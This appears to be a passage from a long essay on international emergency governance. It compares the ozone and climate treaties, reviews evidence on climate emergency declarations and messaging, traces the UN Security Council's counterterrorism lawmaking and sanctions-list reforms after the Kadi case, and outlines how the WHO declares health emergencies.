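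This is supranational control that covers almost the whole world, but it is narrow. Members can adjust limits only on chemicals already on the treaty's list, and adding a new one takes an amendment that each government can refuse. A country can leave with a year's notice. Members have so far settled every adjustment by consensus, so nobody knows how a large country would react to losing a vote. Still, the possibility of a vote probably discourages countries from holding out. In 2007 members agreed to phase out HCFCs, the less harmful chemicals that had replaced many CFCs, about ten years earlier than planned.

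The voting rule also protects poorer countries. At first, the two-thirds majority had to account for at least half of the members' consumption of the chemicals, which favoured rich countries. A 1990 amendment, published by the Ozone Secretariat, instead required separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest, so either group can block a proposal. The Soviet Union had no such protection in the 1940s, when it objected to a proposed atomic authority that American allies could control.

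The Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026 that members had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. According to the WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the last full scientific assessment, in 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The size of the hole varies from year to year with the weather. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since the early 1990s, while the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American agency that studies the oceans and atmosphere, attributes the size of the 2026 hole to an unusually strong polar vortex and still expects recovery later this century.

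Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that leaks of chemicals used as raw materials, which the treaty largely exempts, could combine with space debris to delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. Some producers have also broken the rules. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had been rising for several years, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again. The cheating delayed recovery slightly but did not undo other countries' progress, as a secret atomic arsenal might have done.

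### Why rich countries wanted the treaty and poor countries joined

The United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had done so. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Sunstein, compares the ozone treaty with the 1997 climate treaty and reports American officials' estimates from the time. They put the cost of the ozone treaty to the United States at $21 billion and its benefits at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. Had the country made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion, more than sixty times the cost. Many of those benefits lay a century or more ahead and depended on guesses about people not yet born, but the margin was so wide that even very large errors would not have changed the conclusion.

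Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, reportedly suggested that Americans could wear hats and sunglasses instead of relying on a treaty to protect the ozone layer. President Reagan disliked most environmental regulation, but he sided with the treaty's supporters. Doctors had removed skin cancer from his nose, and ozone loss threatened him and his voters directly.

Self-interest also helps to explain Britain's position. In *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Orszag and Dinan (2011) note that Britain was much more reluctant than the United States to limit CFCs and much keener to limit greenhouse gases. In a blog post, Pielke (2012) disputes Sunstein's emphasis on cost-benefit analysis. The order of events partly supports him, because American negotiators already had instructions in late 1986 to seek a near-complete phase-out, before White House economists endorsed the treaty. The cost-benefit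 analysis probably did more to defend the policy against its opponents than to create it.

The CFC industry was small and concentrated. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and at most a few dozen other companies made the rest. Several of these companies had large research departments and could hope to sell the replacements.

Substitutes for CFCs were only partly developed before the treaty. DuPont had largely stopped looking for them around 1980 because CFCs were cheap and it expected no buyers. When regulation looked likely again in 1986, it resumed the work and estimated that it could bring substitutes to market in about five years. Electronics firms, which had cleaned circuit boards with CFCs, found that soapy water or a redesigned process often worked as well. Governments therefore knew that substitutes were within reach when they signed the treaty, which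 then gave companies a reason to finish developing them.

China and India initially refused to join. They had contributed little to the problem and didn't want to pay Western companies for new chemicals just as millions of their citizens were about to buy a first refrigerator. In 1990 rich countries set up a fund to cover the extra costs, and both countries joined within about two years. According to the Ozone Secretariat, members agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the fund's 2027 to 2029 budget, nearly half of it carried over from earlier years.

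A government could support the ozone treaty without believing that humanity faced extinction, on the same grounds as it might support a vaccine. Sears counts the ozone hole among the successful appeals on behalf of humanity as a whole, and people did make such appeals. But the calculations that persuaded the Reagan administration were about cancer, eye disease and money.

### The voluntary design of the Paris Agreement

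Governments first tried to handle the climate much as they had handled ozone. They signed a general convention in 1992, and in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol rich countries accepted binding limits on their emissions. Five months before Kyoto, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that limited American emissions without limiting those of developing countries. The United States never ratified the protocol. Canada ratified it but missed its target by a wide margin and withdrew in 2011.

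Sunstein reports estimates that Kyoto would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits. Those figures came from one economic model, and newer models usually put the damage from warming much higher, but the incentive problem does not depend on the exact numbers. Suppose that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage worldwide, that preventing it costs $50, and that one country suffers 2% of the damage. If that country prevents the emission, the world gains $150, but the country spends $50 to save $4, so it will be tempted to do little and leave the work to others.

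Some countries may gain from moderate warming, through longer growing seasons or ice-free ports, but it is hard to think of one that could expect to gain from a thinner ozone layer. Magraw (2011), in *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*, recalls that parts of the American government were unhappy when he helped organise a conference in 1990 on winners and losers from climate change.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 works within these incentives. Each country must submit a climate plan every five years, and each new plan should be more ambitious than the last. But each government decides what to promise and has no clear legal duty to achieve it. The agreement requires the committee that oversees compliance to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". On the last day of the talks, American officials noticed that the text said rich countries "shall" set targets for their whole economies. They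 insisted on "should", because a binding target might have required a vote in the Senate.

This weakness made near-universal membership possible. In the months around the Paris conference, analysts expected 3 to 3.5°C of warming by 2100. Their estimates have since fallen, partly because solar and wind power became cheaper, for which the agreement deserves only part of the credit.

### What climate emergency declarations changed

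In December 2016 the council of Darebin, a suburb of Melbourne, became the first government in the world to declare a climate emergency. Few people outside Australia noticed, but the idea spread quickly after the school strikes and street protests of 2018 and 2019. The British, Irish and Canadian parliaments declared climate emergencies within seven weeks of one another in 2019, and the European Parliament followed that November. More than 2,300 local and national governments in about 40 countries have now done the same.

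The declarations seldom created new legal powers. The House of Commons passed its motion in May 2019 without a vote, and it did not bind the government. Eight weeks later Britain adopted a legal duty to reach net zero emissions by 2050. But ministers had already asked their official advisers in October 2018 to study that target, and the advisers recommended it the day after the motion passed. The same public pressure probably contributed to both the motion and the target.

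Other governments made decisions that are hard to reconcile with an emergency. Canada approved the expansion of an oil pipeline the day after its declaration. New Zealand declared an emergency in 2020 and promised a carbon-neutral public sector by 2025, but a government elected later lifted the country's ban on offshore oil and gas exploration in 2025.

I know of no good evidence that emergency declarations by themselves reduced national emissions. Such evidence would be hard to get, because declarations tend to be made in places where people already care about the climate. Local declarations may have been more useful, since some British councils hired staff and set carbon budgets after making them. But councils control only a small share of the emissions in their areas.

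In Copenhagen School terms, many audiences accepted the claim of an emergency but few granted exceptional measures. Shao (2025) argues in *Beyond Apocalypse* that politicians hold back partly because such measures are risky and partly because, as Wæver had noted, there is no enemy behind the damage. He notes that China officially describes climate change as a security issue but still handles it within normal politics. Attempts to involve the UN Security Council, which can bind states in an emergency, have gone badly. In December 2021 Russia vetoed a draft resolution that set no limits on emissions but would have made climate change a regular part of the council's work on preventing conflict.

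### The climate regime in 2025 and 2026

Law students in the South Pacific sought binding obligations another way. They persuaded the government of Vanuatu, which persuaded the UN General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice what international law requires of states. In a unanimous answer in July 2025, the judges called climate change an "urgent and existential threat" and held that a country's plan under the Paris Agreement must reflect its highest possible ambition. States also have a duty under customary law, which does not depend on any treaty, to take care not to do significant harm to the climate. Licensing or subsidising fossil fuels could breach this duty, and a state that breaches it may have to stop and pay compensation.

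The opinion is advisory, so no government has to obey it. Its main effect so far has been on lawsuits, where claimants can use it to interpret binding laws. But it also weakens the view that the Paris Agreement is purely voluntary, and it means a country would still have some obligations after leaving it.

The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026, joining Iran, Libya and Yemen outside it. The same month, the Trump administration announced that it would also leave the 1992 convention, which the Senate had approved without opposition. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimated in its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) that the American withdrawal from Paris would add about 0.1°C to expected warming. That is a serious loss from a single decision, but most of the value of other countries' efforts survives the departure of the second-largest emitter, which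 shows that the climate is far from being a weakest-link problem.

In its next annual review, in October 2026, UNEP concluded that the world can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C of warming, the more ambitious of the limits agreed in Paris. Emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that expresses other greenhouse gases as amounts of carbon dioxide. That was about the same as in 2024. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions growth has slowed from an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% since 2016.

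Countries would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035 to hold peak warming to 1.7 or 1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100. Their current plans, if carried out in full, would cut emissions by 11 to 15%. The difference in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes, more than a quarter of current global emissions, according to UNEP's summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The plans would lead to about 2.6°C of warming this century, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Existing policies would lead to 2.8°C.

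### Experiments on the word "emergency"

Some campaigners and editors concluded that mild wording had kept the public from grasping the danger. In May 2019 *The Guardian* told its journalists to prefer "climate emergency" and "climate crisis" to "climate change". Its editor, Katharine Viner, thought the older term sounded "rather passive and gentle". *From "Climate Change" to "Climate Crisis"?* describes the new style guide as an effort to be both scientifically precise and clear.

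Feldman and Hart (2021), in *Upping the ante?*, tested whether such terms make a difference. They showed 2,333 people (New Statesman, 2021) news tweets that used "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency" and described the effects of warming, action against it, or both. The choice of term had no effect on fear, hope, support for policies, intended political action, or belief that people can solve the problem together. "Emergency" slightly lowered the story's credibility and newsworthiness, according to Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021). The subject of the story mattered more. Reading about the effects of warming made people more afraid and less confident that anyone could do something about it.

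In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and many co-authors published a much bigger test, with 59,440 people in 63 countries. They compared eleven short exercises and messages, including a deliberately alarming text about the consequences of warming. The alarming text increased people's willingness to share climate information by about 12%, more than anything else they tried. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised support for climate policies the most, but by only 2.6%. They also let people do a tedious task in return for a donation to plant trees. None of the exercises or messages made people do more of the task, and several made them do less.

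Hopeful stories may hold people's attention better. Alyssa Sinclair and her colleagues worked with journalists from the Associated Press and the *Tampa Bay Times* to write different versions of real climate headlines and opening sentences. According to the Center for Media at Risk's *How Climate News Framing Impacts Readers* (2026), versions that stressed opportunity improved readers' mood, made them more willing to read and share the story, and helped them remember it. It is not surprising that these effects were larger than those Feldman and Hart found, since this study varied a story's whole emphasis and theirs changed only a term.

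These experiments measured reactions to a single brief exposure. Years of emergency language might build support that such tests can't detect, or might wear people out. The experiments also didn't measure the reactions of governments, whose agreement supranational control needs. Still, the results give little reason to think that stronger language would have led to a stronger treaty.

### The dispute over deadlines

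Mike Hulme, a geographer at Cambridge, thinks emergency politics is harmful even when it works. He accepts that people are warming the planet and should stop. In a 2019 essay and in his book *Climate Change Isn't Everything* (2023), he argues that declaring an emergency puts one number above every other goal, either the global temperature or the date of net zero emissions. Poor countries also need cheap energy, and a rule that judges every project by its carbon emissions could keep a clinic from getting electricity. Declaring an emergency also helps governments that want to bypass debate, and it makes drastic remedies look reasonable, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight.

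Hulme is especially critical of deadlines. In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported that keeping warming to 1.5°C would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030. Newspapers and campaigners turned this into "twelve years to save the planet". In 2019 Hulme, Shinichiro Asayama and others warned that such a deadline misrepresents the science, because damage grows with each fraction of a degree rather than starting on a set date. When the date passes, some people will conclude that the warning was false and others that it is too late to act.

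Events since then support part of this. Warming can no longer be limited to 1.5°C without first exceeding that level for a period, and UNEP has had to explain that exceeding it does not create "a single uniform state of risk".

The best reply is that delay does damage whether or not there is a deadline. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so warming depends on the total that people have emitted. The panel's central estimate is 0.45°C of warming for every trillion tonnes. At about 42 billion tonnes a year, five years of emissions add 210 billion tonnes, or a little under 0.1°C. Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* reports a UNEP figure that agrees with this. Each five-year delay therefore adds about a tenth of a degree, which will persist unless somebody later removes the gas at great expense.

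Timothy Lenton and six other scientists tried to make the idea of a climate emergency precise in *Nature* in November 2019. They wrote it as

E = p × D × τ / T

where p is the probability of a bad outcome, D is the damage, τ is the time people need to react, and T is the time left to prevent it. If τ is larger than T, people have lost control. Suppose an ice sheet will begin an irreversible collapse in 25 years unless emissions stop, and the world needs 30 years to stop them. The ratio is 1.2, and it is already too late to be sure of saving the ice sheet, even though nothing visible has happened.

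The formula shows, as Hulme's argument does not, that a slow danger can still be urgent if the response is slower. But T has a definite value only where there is a threshold, and scientists can give only wide ranges for the thresholds of ice sheets and ocean currents. Most of the damage from warming has no threshold, and therefore no T. So the climate passes the test of whether delay closes off the remedy, but the remedy is lost gradually, which makes it easy for each government to wait a little longer.

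Hulme's fear of emergency powers also looks exaggerated so far, since the governments that declared climate emergencies mostly carried on as before. His criticism of deadlines is stronger, though it applies better to predictions of disaster such as "twelve years to save the planet", which assigned no task to anyone, than to legal obligations. The ozone treaty set many deadlines for a limited number of companies to stop making particular products, and the companies mostly met them.

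### A greenhouse gas under the ozone treaty

The ozone and climate problems differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell from their treaties alone which differences mattered. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) offer a better comparison. Companies introduced them to replace CFCs, and they don't deplete the ozone layer, but many of them warm the climate over a thousand times as much as carbon dioxide, tonne for tonne. In 2016, the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali to add HFCs to the treaty, with binding cuts. The 2022 assessment estimated that this would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

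The US Senate, which had never accepted binding limits on carbon dioxide, approved the HFC amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. American chemical companies had lobbied for it because they had invested in the next generation of coolants and expected to sell them. HFCs had few producers and known substitutes, and the ozone treaty already had a functioning fund and a rule against trading with countries that hadn't joined. The warming from HFCs is no more urgent than that from coal, and governments were dealing with both in the same years.

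The comparison has limits. HFCs cause only a few per cent of current warming, so controlling them threatened no country's economy. Having few actors is also not enough to make control easy. A few dozen companies produce the fossil fuels behind half of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from energy and cement, but many belong to governments that depend on the income. DuPont had other chemicals to sell when it gave up CFCs, whereas Saudi Arabia has no comparable replacement for oil.

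Governments are trying to copy parts of the ozone treaty. Since January 2026 the European Union has applied a carbon charge to imports such as steel and cement, which gives other countries a reason to price carbon themselves. India and China object to it as protectionism, much as developing countries once objected to labour standards in trade rules. The falling price of clean energy may achieve more. UNEP notes that solar and wind power have grown faster since 2015 than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted. If prices keep falling, governments will find it easier to accept binding limits on emissions, although those limits may also become less necessary.

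## Terrorism after 2001 and emergency law made by the UN Security Council

On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after al-Qaida attacked New York and Washington, the UN Security Council ordered every country to change its laws on terrorism. Few emergencies, if any, have produced binding global rules so quickly, and those rules still apply. By contrast, the Council has never told any country how much carbon dioxide it may emit.

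### What Resolution 1373 required

In 1999 the UN General Assembly adopted a treaty against the financing of terrorism. It needed 22 ratifications to take effect, and by the day of the attacks it had four. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373* (2001) imposed the treaty's main provisions on every state. It requires states to make it a crime to give or collect money for terrorism. They must also freeze the assets of terrorists and their supporters, refuse them shelter, stop them from crossing borders and bring them to trial. A committee of the Council's fifteen members would monitor progress, and governments had 90 days to send it a first report, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001).

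The Council could do this because every UN member has promised, by joining, to carry out its decisions. Chapter VII of the UN Charter allows it to order sanctions or military action once it has found a threat to peace. Until 2001 it had used this power in response to particular conflicts. In 1992, for example, it imposed sanctions on Libya for refusing to hand over two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. It suspended the sanctions in 1999, after Libya surrendered the men. Resolution 1373, by contrast, concerned terrorism in general, applied to all states and had no end date.

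The political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, describes this as a change from policing to legislating. Vabulas (2020), in a review of his later book, *Emergency Powers of International Organizations*, writes that the Council "ruled by decree". Several international lawyers concluded that the Council had exceeded its powers under the Charter, but the permanent members maintained that it had not.

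The Council held no public debate before its unanimous vote. Colombia had a seat on the Council that year, and its deputy ambassador, Andrés Franco, later asked, "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?" The United States wrote most of the text, with some British help, and based it largely on American law.

Governments complied quickly, at least formally. All of them sent a first report within about two years, and almost every state has since joined the 1999 treaty. The monitoring committee cannot punish anyone, so much of the pressure came from the Financial Action Task Force, a group of mostly rich governments. It publicly names countries with weak controls on dirty money, which makes banks wary of them. Krisch found this kind of informal pressure growing alongside international law.

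The resolution did not define terrorism, which left each government to define it for itself. Kreuder-Sonnen reports that the worst effects were in smaller developing countries, where governments used the new rules against domestic opponents. Ethiopia passed a broad terrorism law in 2009 and used it in 2012 to sentence the journalist Eskinder Nega to eighteen years in prison. Such governments could jail critics without the UN's permission, so nobody can say how much of this repression the resolution caused. But it gave them a respectable reason, and the committee was asking them what they had done about terrorism. In 2003 the Council told states to respect human rights law when carrying out the measures, but it has never imposed a definition of terrorism.

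### Weapons of mass destruction in private hands

The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons deal mainly with governments. In February 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, confessed on television to selling nuclear technology abroad. His network had supplied Libya, Iran and North Korea, partly through private firms in several countries. Some of these firms had broken no local law.

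In April 2004 the Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to outlaw the making, possession or transfer of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by private groups, to guard and account for the materials, and to control exports. Brazil, India, Pakistan and other countries objected that the Charter gave the Council no authority to legislate and that one body should not both write the rules and enforce them. Supporters replied that these weapons in terrorists' hands were the greatest danger to mankind. After the critics won some changes to the wording, Brazil and Pakistan, which both had seats on the Council, voted for the resolution.

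The Council legislated again in 2014 and 2017. The 2014 resolution was aimed at people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups, and the 2017 resolution ordered states to collect airline passenger records and biometric data. Kreuder-Sonnen notes that by 2014 hardly anyone outside universities was still objecting.

### How a person got onto the sanctions list

The Council also punished individuals. Its list began in 1999 with sanctions against the Taliban, who were sheltering Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan, and a year later it added bin Laden and his associates. In January 2002 the Council dropped the connection to Afghanistan, so the list could include anyone anywhere, for an unlimited time. In those early years the procedure went as follows:

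1. A government sent a name to a committee of the Council's fifteen members, with a statement of reasons that could be very short.
2. The other members had 48 hours to object. If none did, the committee added the name.
3. Every state then had to freeze the person's assets, bar them from entering or passing through its territory, and prevent anyone from supplying them with weapons.
4. The person often found out from a bank or the news. To get off the list, they had to persuade the government of the country they lived in or held citizenship of to take up their case, and then all fifteen members had to agree, including the one that had proposed the name.

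The person never got a hearing. Officials had a good reason not to hold one beforehand, because anyone warned of a freeze would have moved the money. Intelligence agencies also refused to show their evidence to suspects, or even to most of the governments voting on the sanctions. The Council regarded the sanctions as prevention, not punishment, so it saw no need to prove a crime. But the risk of someone moving the money ended once banks froze it, and therefore can't explain why people waited years for anyone to examine their case.

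Some listings were based on very little evidence. In November 2001 the committee listed al-Barakaat, a network that Somalis abroad used to send money home, along with three Somali-born Swedes who worked with it. Two of the men got off the list after nine months with the Swedish government's help, and the third stayed on it until 2006. Staff of the American commission on the September 11 attacks later reported that the FBI could not substantiate any link between al-Barakaat and terrorism. Another listed man, the elderly businessman Youssef Nada, lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of less than two square kilometres surrounded by Switzerland. He could not leave the enclave for years because Switzerland enforced the travel ban, even after Swiss prosecutors dropped their case against him in 2005.

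### The Kadi case

The committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman with assets in Europe, in October 2001. The European Union froze his money two days later by copying his name into a regulation. Kadi denied supporting terrorism, and no court ever convicted him of it. He could not sue the Security Council, because no court has jurisdiction over it, but he could challenge the EU regulation.

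Kadi lost in 2005, when a lower EU court held that it could not review a measure that merely carried out the Security Council's orders, except to check it against the few rules of international law that no authority may ever break. The EU's highest court overturned this in September 2008, in a joint judgment on his case and that of al-Barakaat's Swedish foundation. It accepted that the authorities did not have to warn people before freezing their money. But they had to give reasons afterwards and let a court review them, and they had done neither. The judges said they were ruling only on EU law, not on the Security Council's resolution. They gave the EU three months to correct the fault.

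The European Commission obtained a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, considered his reply and kept him on the list. He sued again and won in 2010. The Commission, EU governments and Britain appealed, and in July 2013 the EU's highest court ruled for Kadi a final time. It held that at least one of the stated reasons for a listing must have a solid factual basis, and it found no evidence for the allegations that Kadi had denied.

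The European authorities had little chance of winning, because any evidence against Kadi belonged to other governments that would not share it. The UN Charter also required EU countries to keep Kadi's money frozen, but the EU's own court had ruled the freeze unlawful. Critics of the rulings feared that the Security Council's orders would bind nobody if every region's judges could review them. EU countries never had to choose between the two obligations, because the UN committee had removed Kadi from its list in October 2012, after nearly eleven years.

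### The Ombudsperson

The Council made concessions while these cases went on. In 2006 it let listed people apply for removal themselves, and in June 2008 it told the committee to publish reasons for each listing. In December 2009, fifteen months after the first Kadi judgment, it created an independent Ombudsperson to examine these requests. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, took the post in 2010.

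At first the office could only write reports for the committee. The EU court that ruled for Kadi in 2010 said this was no substitute for a judge. The Council strengthened the office in June 2011. The Ombudsperson now gathers information from governments, interviews the person and recommends whether to keep the listing. If the recommendation is to remove the name, it comes off after 60 days unless all fifteen committee members vote to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Council. Neither happened during Prost's five years in office. One government could keep a person on the list under the old rules, but now it must be willing to take the dispute to the Council.

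By September 2024 the committee had decided 102 cases through this process, granting 71 requests and refusing 31 (United Nations, 2024). This took 66 people and 28 organisations off the list. The success rate has fallen sharply, from about four in five of the 62 cases completed by July 2016, when there had been 12 refusals (United Nations, 2016), to 21 of the next 40. The weakest listings from 2001 and 2002 had probably been removed by 2016, and newer ones, many of them for Islamic State members, may rest on better evidence. The office may also have become more cautious, which the figures alone can't rule out.

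The Ombudsperson's office is still not a court, and it depends on governments for evidence and access. The United Nations (2021) reported that one state would not let the Ombudsperson meet a petitioner in person, so they spoke by video. Prost complained about the office's limited powers when she left in 2015, according to the Charity & Security Network. After her successor resigned in 2017, the post was empty for almost a year. People on the Council's other sanctions lists cannot use the office.

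Political influence still helps people get off the sanctions list. In November 2025 the Council itself removed Ahmed al-Sharaa, Syria's president and a former leader of al-Qaida's branch there, a few days before he visited the White House.

### Which emergency powers become permanent

In 2026 the Council still has almost all the powers it claimed after 2001. The Resolution 1540 committee has a mandate until 2032. In December 2025 the Council voted unanimously to extend the mandate of the 1373 committee's expert body until January 2029, according to the United Nations' *Threats to international peace and security caused by terrorist acts* (2025). The American draft did not change the body's tasks, according to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2025). The ISIL and Al-Qaida sanctions list is also still active. The committee added a man in March 2026, according to the United Nations'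 *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry* (2026), and three names came off in October, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 26, 2026* (2026). The Council has retreated substantially only in how it treats individuals.

Kreuder-Sonnen tries to explain this difference. He argues that international organisations can take on emergency powers much as governments do, by claiming that necessity allows them to exceed their normal limits and override the rights of those they govern. He calls this an "authority leap" because it happens suddenly and openly, unlike the slow growth of a bureaucracy. He found such leaps in the Security Council, in the EU during the euro crisis and in the World Health Organization's response to SARS. All of them had at least the tacit consent of the most powerful members, which he considers a necessary condition.

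Such powers tend to last because the states that gained from them are usually the ones that can block their repeal, and because each use becomes a precedent for the next. Repealing Resolution 1373 would take nine votes on the Council and no veto, so one permanent member could keep it in force indefinitely.

But some powers do shrink. In E-International Relations' *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*, an article about his book, Kreuder-Sonnen argues that the outcome depends on which side can make a convincing case about proportionality. Supporters must convince people that the crisis continues and that the measures work. Opponents must show that the harm is excessive, which is easiest when the measures violate rights that almost everyone recognises. In 2004 fear of terrorism was high and Resolution 1540 restricted only the freedom of states, so the objections persuaded few people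 who did not already share them. By the main fight over the list, between 2006 and 2012, that fear had receded, and opponents could point to people who had lost access to their money without a hearing. In 2009 a Canadian judge compared the system to Kafka's *The Trial*. The United States and most other permanent members wanted to keep both powers, so Kreuder-Sonnen reasons that their influence cannot explain why only one was cut back.

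This is plausible, since the Council made concessions in 2006 and June 2008, before it had lost in Europe's highest court. But in his earlier article he attributes the survival of the Council's lawmaking mostly to the strength of the permanent members. Courts may also matter more than his theory implies. Kadi could sue in Europe, and European judges could release money that the Council wanted frozen. A government that disliked Resolution 1373 had no comparable court. The Council's two biggest concessions, in 2009 and 2011, each came within about fifteen months after a defeat in Kadi's case. If so, opponents of an emergency power need both a good argument and a way to block the power if that argument is ignored.

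### Why this worked when atomic control did not

The Soviet Union and the United States failed to agree on the Baruch Plan in three years of negotiations. In 2001 Russia, China and the United States agreed on the Security Council's counterterrorism law in less than three weeks, partly because none of them had to give up anything it wanted. Russia was fighting separatists in Chechnya and China was suppressing Uyghur groups in Xinjiang, and both welcomed the chance to call their opponents terrorists with the Council's approval. The United States already had most of the laws it was asking others to pass. Unlike the Baruch Plan, the new law did not require any of the three to let foreign inspectors into its weapons plants.

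Other countries made most of the adjustments. Kreuder-Sonnen finds that weaker Western democracies tightened their security laws in ways that somewhat eroded constitutional rights. Resolution 1540 is even more unequal, since it orders every government to keep nuclear weapons from private groups but doesn't restrict the five permanent members' own arsenals. Both resolutions deserve some suspicion when judged by whether they bind the strongest states, although keeping nuclear weapons from terrorists is plainly in everyone's interest.

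The Security Council also already had the legal power to act. An atomic authority would have needed a new treaty, which the Senate and the Soviet leadership could each have refused. But governments had accepted the Council's authority decades before 2001, and fifteen of them could bind the rest in one evening. Unlike atomic control, the rules against terrorism also do not need perfect compliance. A country that fails to freeze a bank account makes an attack somewhat easier, but it gains no decisive advantage over countries that obeyed. Each government could therefore comply without being sure that all the others would.

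### Whether the threat was large enough

The September 11 attacks killed almost 3,000 people in one morning, but terrorism kills far fewer people than traffic or work does. By one common count, it killed about 33,000 people in 2014, the deadliest recent year, mostly in countries already at war. It has never threatened the survival of the United States, let alone of humanity.

Past deaths are an incomplete measure, however. In September 2001 nobody knew whether more attacks were coming, which was a good reason to act fast but a much weaker reason to make rules with no end date. The possibility of a terrorist nuclear bomb is a better reason for permanent rules. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which had trained chemists and its own factory, released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Private groups can evidently make chemical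 weapons, though killing on a vast scale with them seems to be hard. If one country leaves plutonium or a dangerous virus unguarded, thieves can use it anywhere, so laws in the willing countries are not enough. Most of what Resolution 1540 requires is also a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent. It probably has the strongest justification of the Council's measures.

The financial measures are harder to judge. The American commission estimated that the September 11 plot had cost between $400,000 and $500,000, a tiny amount among the world's bank transfers. UN monitors reported in 2002 that governments had frozen about $112 million in the first months after the attacks but only about $10 million in the next eight months. Some of the money frozen early, such as al-Barakaat's, may have had no connection to terrorism. The commission thought following terrorists' money was more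 useful than seizing it, because tracing the money led investigators to people.

Listing people without a hearing fails Floyd's requirement that emergency measures do as little harm as possible. The Council could have used a milder version from the start, freezing the money first and letting someone independent examine the evidence soon afterwards. The system has worked roughly that way since 2011, and the Council has neither abandoned the list nor shown that it became useless.

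Floyd also holds that emergency measures should end when the threat does. In September 2026, on the twenty-fifth anniversary of the attacks, the Council adopted its first formal statement on terrorism in five years, after tense negotiations, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that the Council expressed concern about rising deaths and the spread of terrorism to new regions. Those are reasons to keep the measures, but also reasons to doubt how well they have worked. The Council itself decides whether the emergency continues, and if deaths had fallen, its members could have cited that as proof that the measures were working and should stay.

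## Pandemics and the World Health Organization's emergency system

The Security Council had no set test for deciding that terrorism was a worldwide emergency, but the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, has one for disease. Its director-general can declare an international emergency under a standing procedure, which some people want to copy for AI incidents.

The procedure comes from the International Health Regulations, which had 197 parties by the end of 2025. Governments rewrote them in 2005, after SARS, a new lung disease, spread from China to more than two dozen countries. During that outbreak, the WHO warned travellers away from places such as Toronto without clear legal authority, which Kreuder-Sonnen counts as an authority leap. The new rules gave the WHO a legal basis for such warnings. They also bind any WHO member that does not reject them by a deadline.

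### How the WHO declares an emergency

The procedure has six steps:

1. A government assesses any unusual outbreak on its territory. It must always report smallpox, SARS, polio caused by a wild virus and any new type of human influenza. For anything else it asks whether the event is serious, whether it is unexpected, whether it could spread abroad and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If two answers are yes, it must tell the WHO within 24 hours.
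2. The WHO also follows news reports and other sources. It can ask a government to confirm a rumour, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply.
3. The director-general consults the affected government. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the process continues, so the government has no veto.
4. A committee of outside experts gives advice. The director-general chooses its members, who should include at least one expert nominated by the affected country.
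5. The director-general decides, and can overrule the committee.
6. The director-general issues temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless renewed.

A "public health emergency of international concern" is legally defined as an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. The WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) reproduces the legal definitions, which describe the WHO's recommendations as "non-binding advice".

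Governments have some binding duties. A government that turns travellers away during an outbreak must give the WHO its health reasons, base the measure on scientific evidence and restrict people no more than necessary. But the WHO can only ask the government to reconsider, and no court can hear a complaint unless the governments involved have accepted arbitration.

The WHO usually advises against closing borders, partly to encourage honest reporting. A government that announces an outbreak may lose tourists and exports within days, so it has good reason to conceal one. In November 2021, South African scientists quickly reported a new COVID-19 variant, Omicron, and dozens of countries banned flights from southern Africa, although the variant was already in Europe.

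### Nine declarations since 2009

| Disease | Declared | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | April 2009 | August 2010 |
| Polio | May 2014 | still in force |
| Ebola, West Africa | August 2014 | March 2016 |
| Zika | February 2016 | November 2016 |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | July 2019 | June 2020 |
| COVID-19 | January 2020 | May 2023 |
| Mpox | July 2022 | May 2023 |
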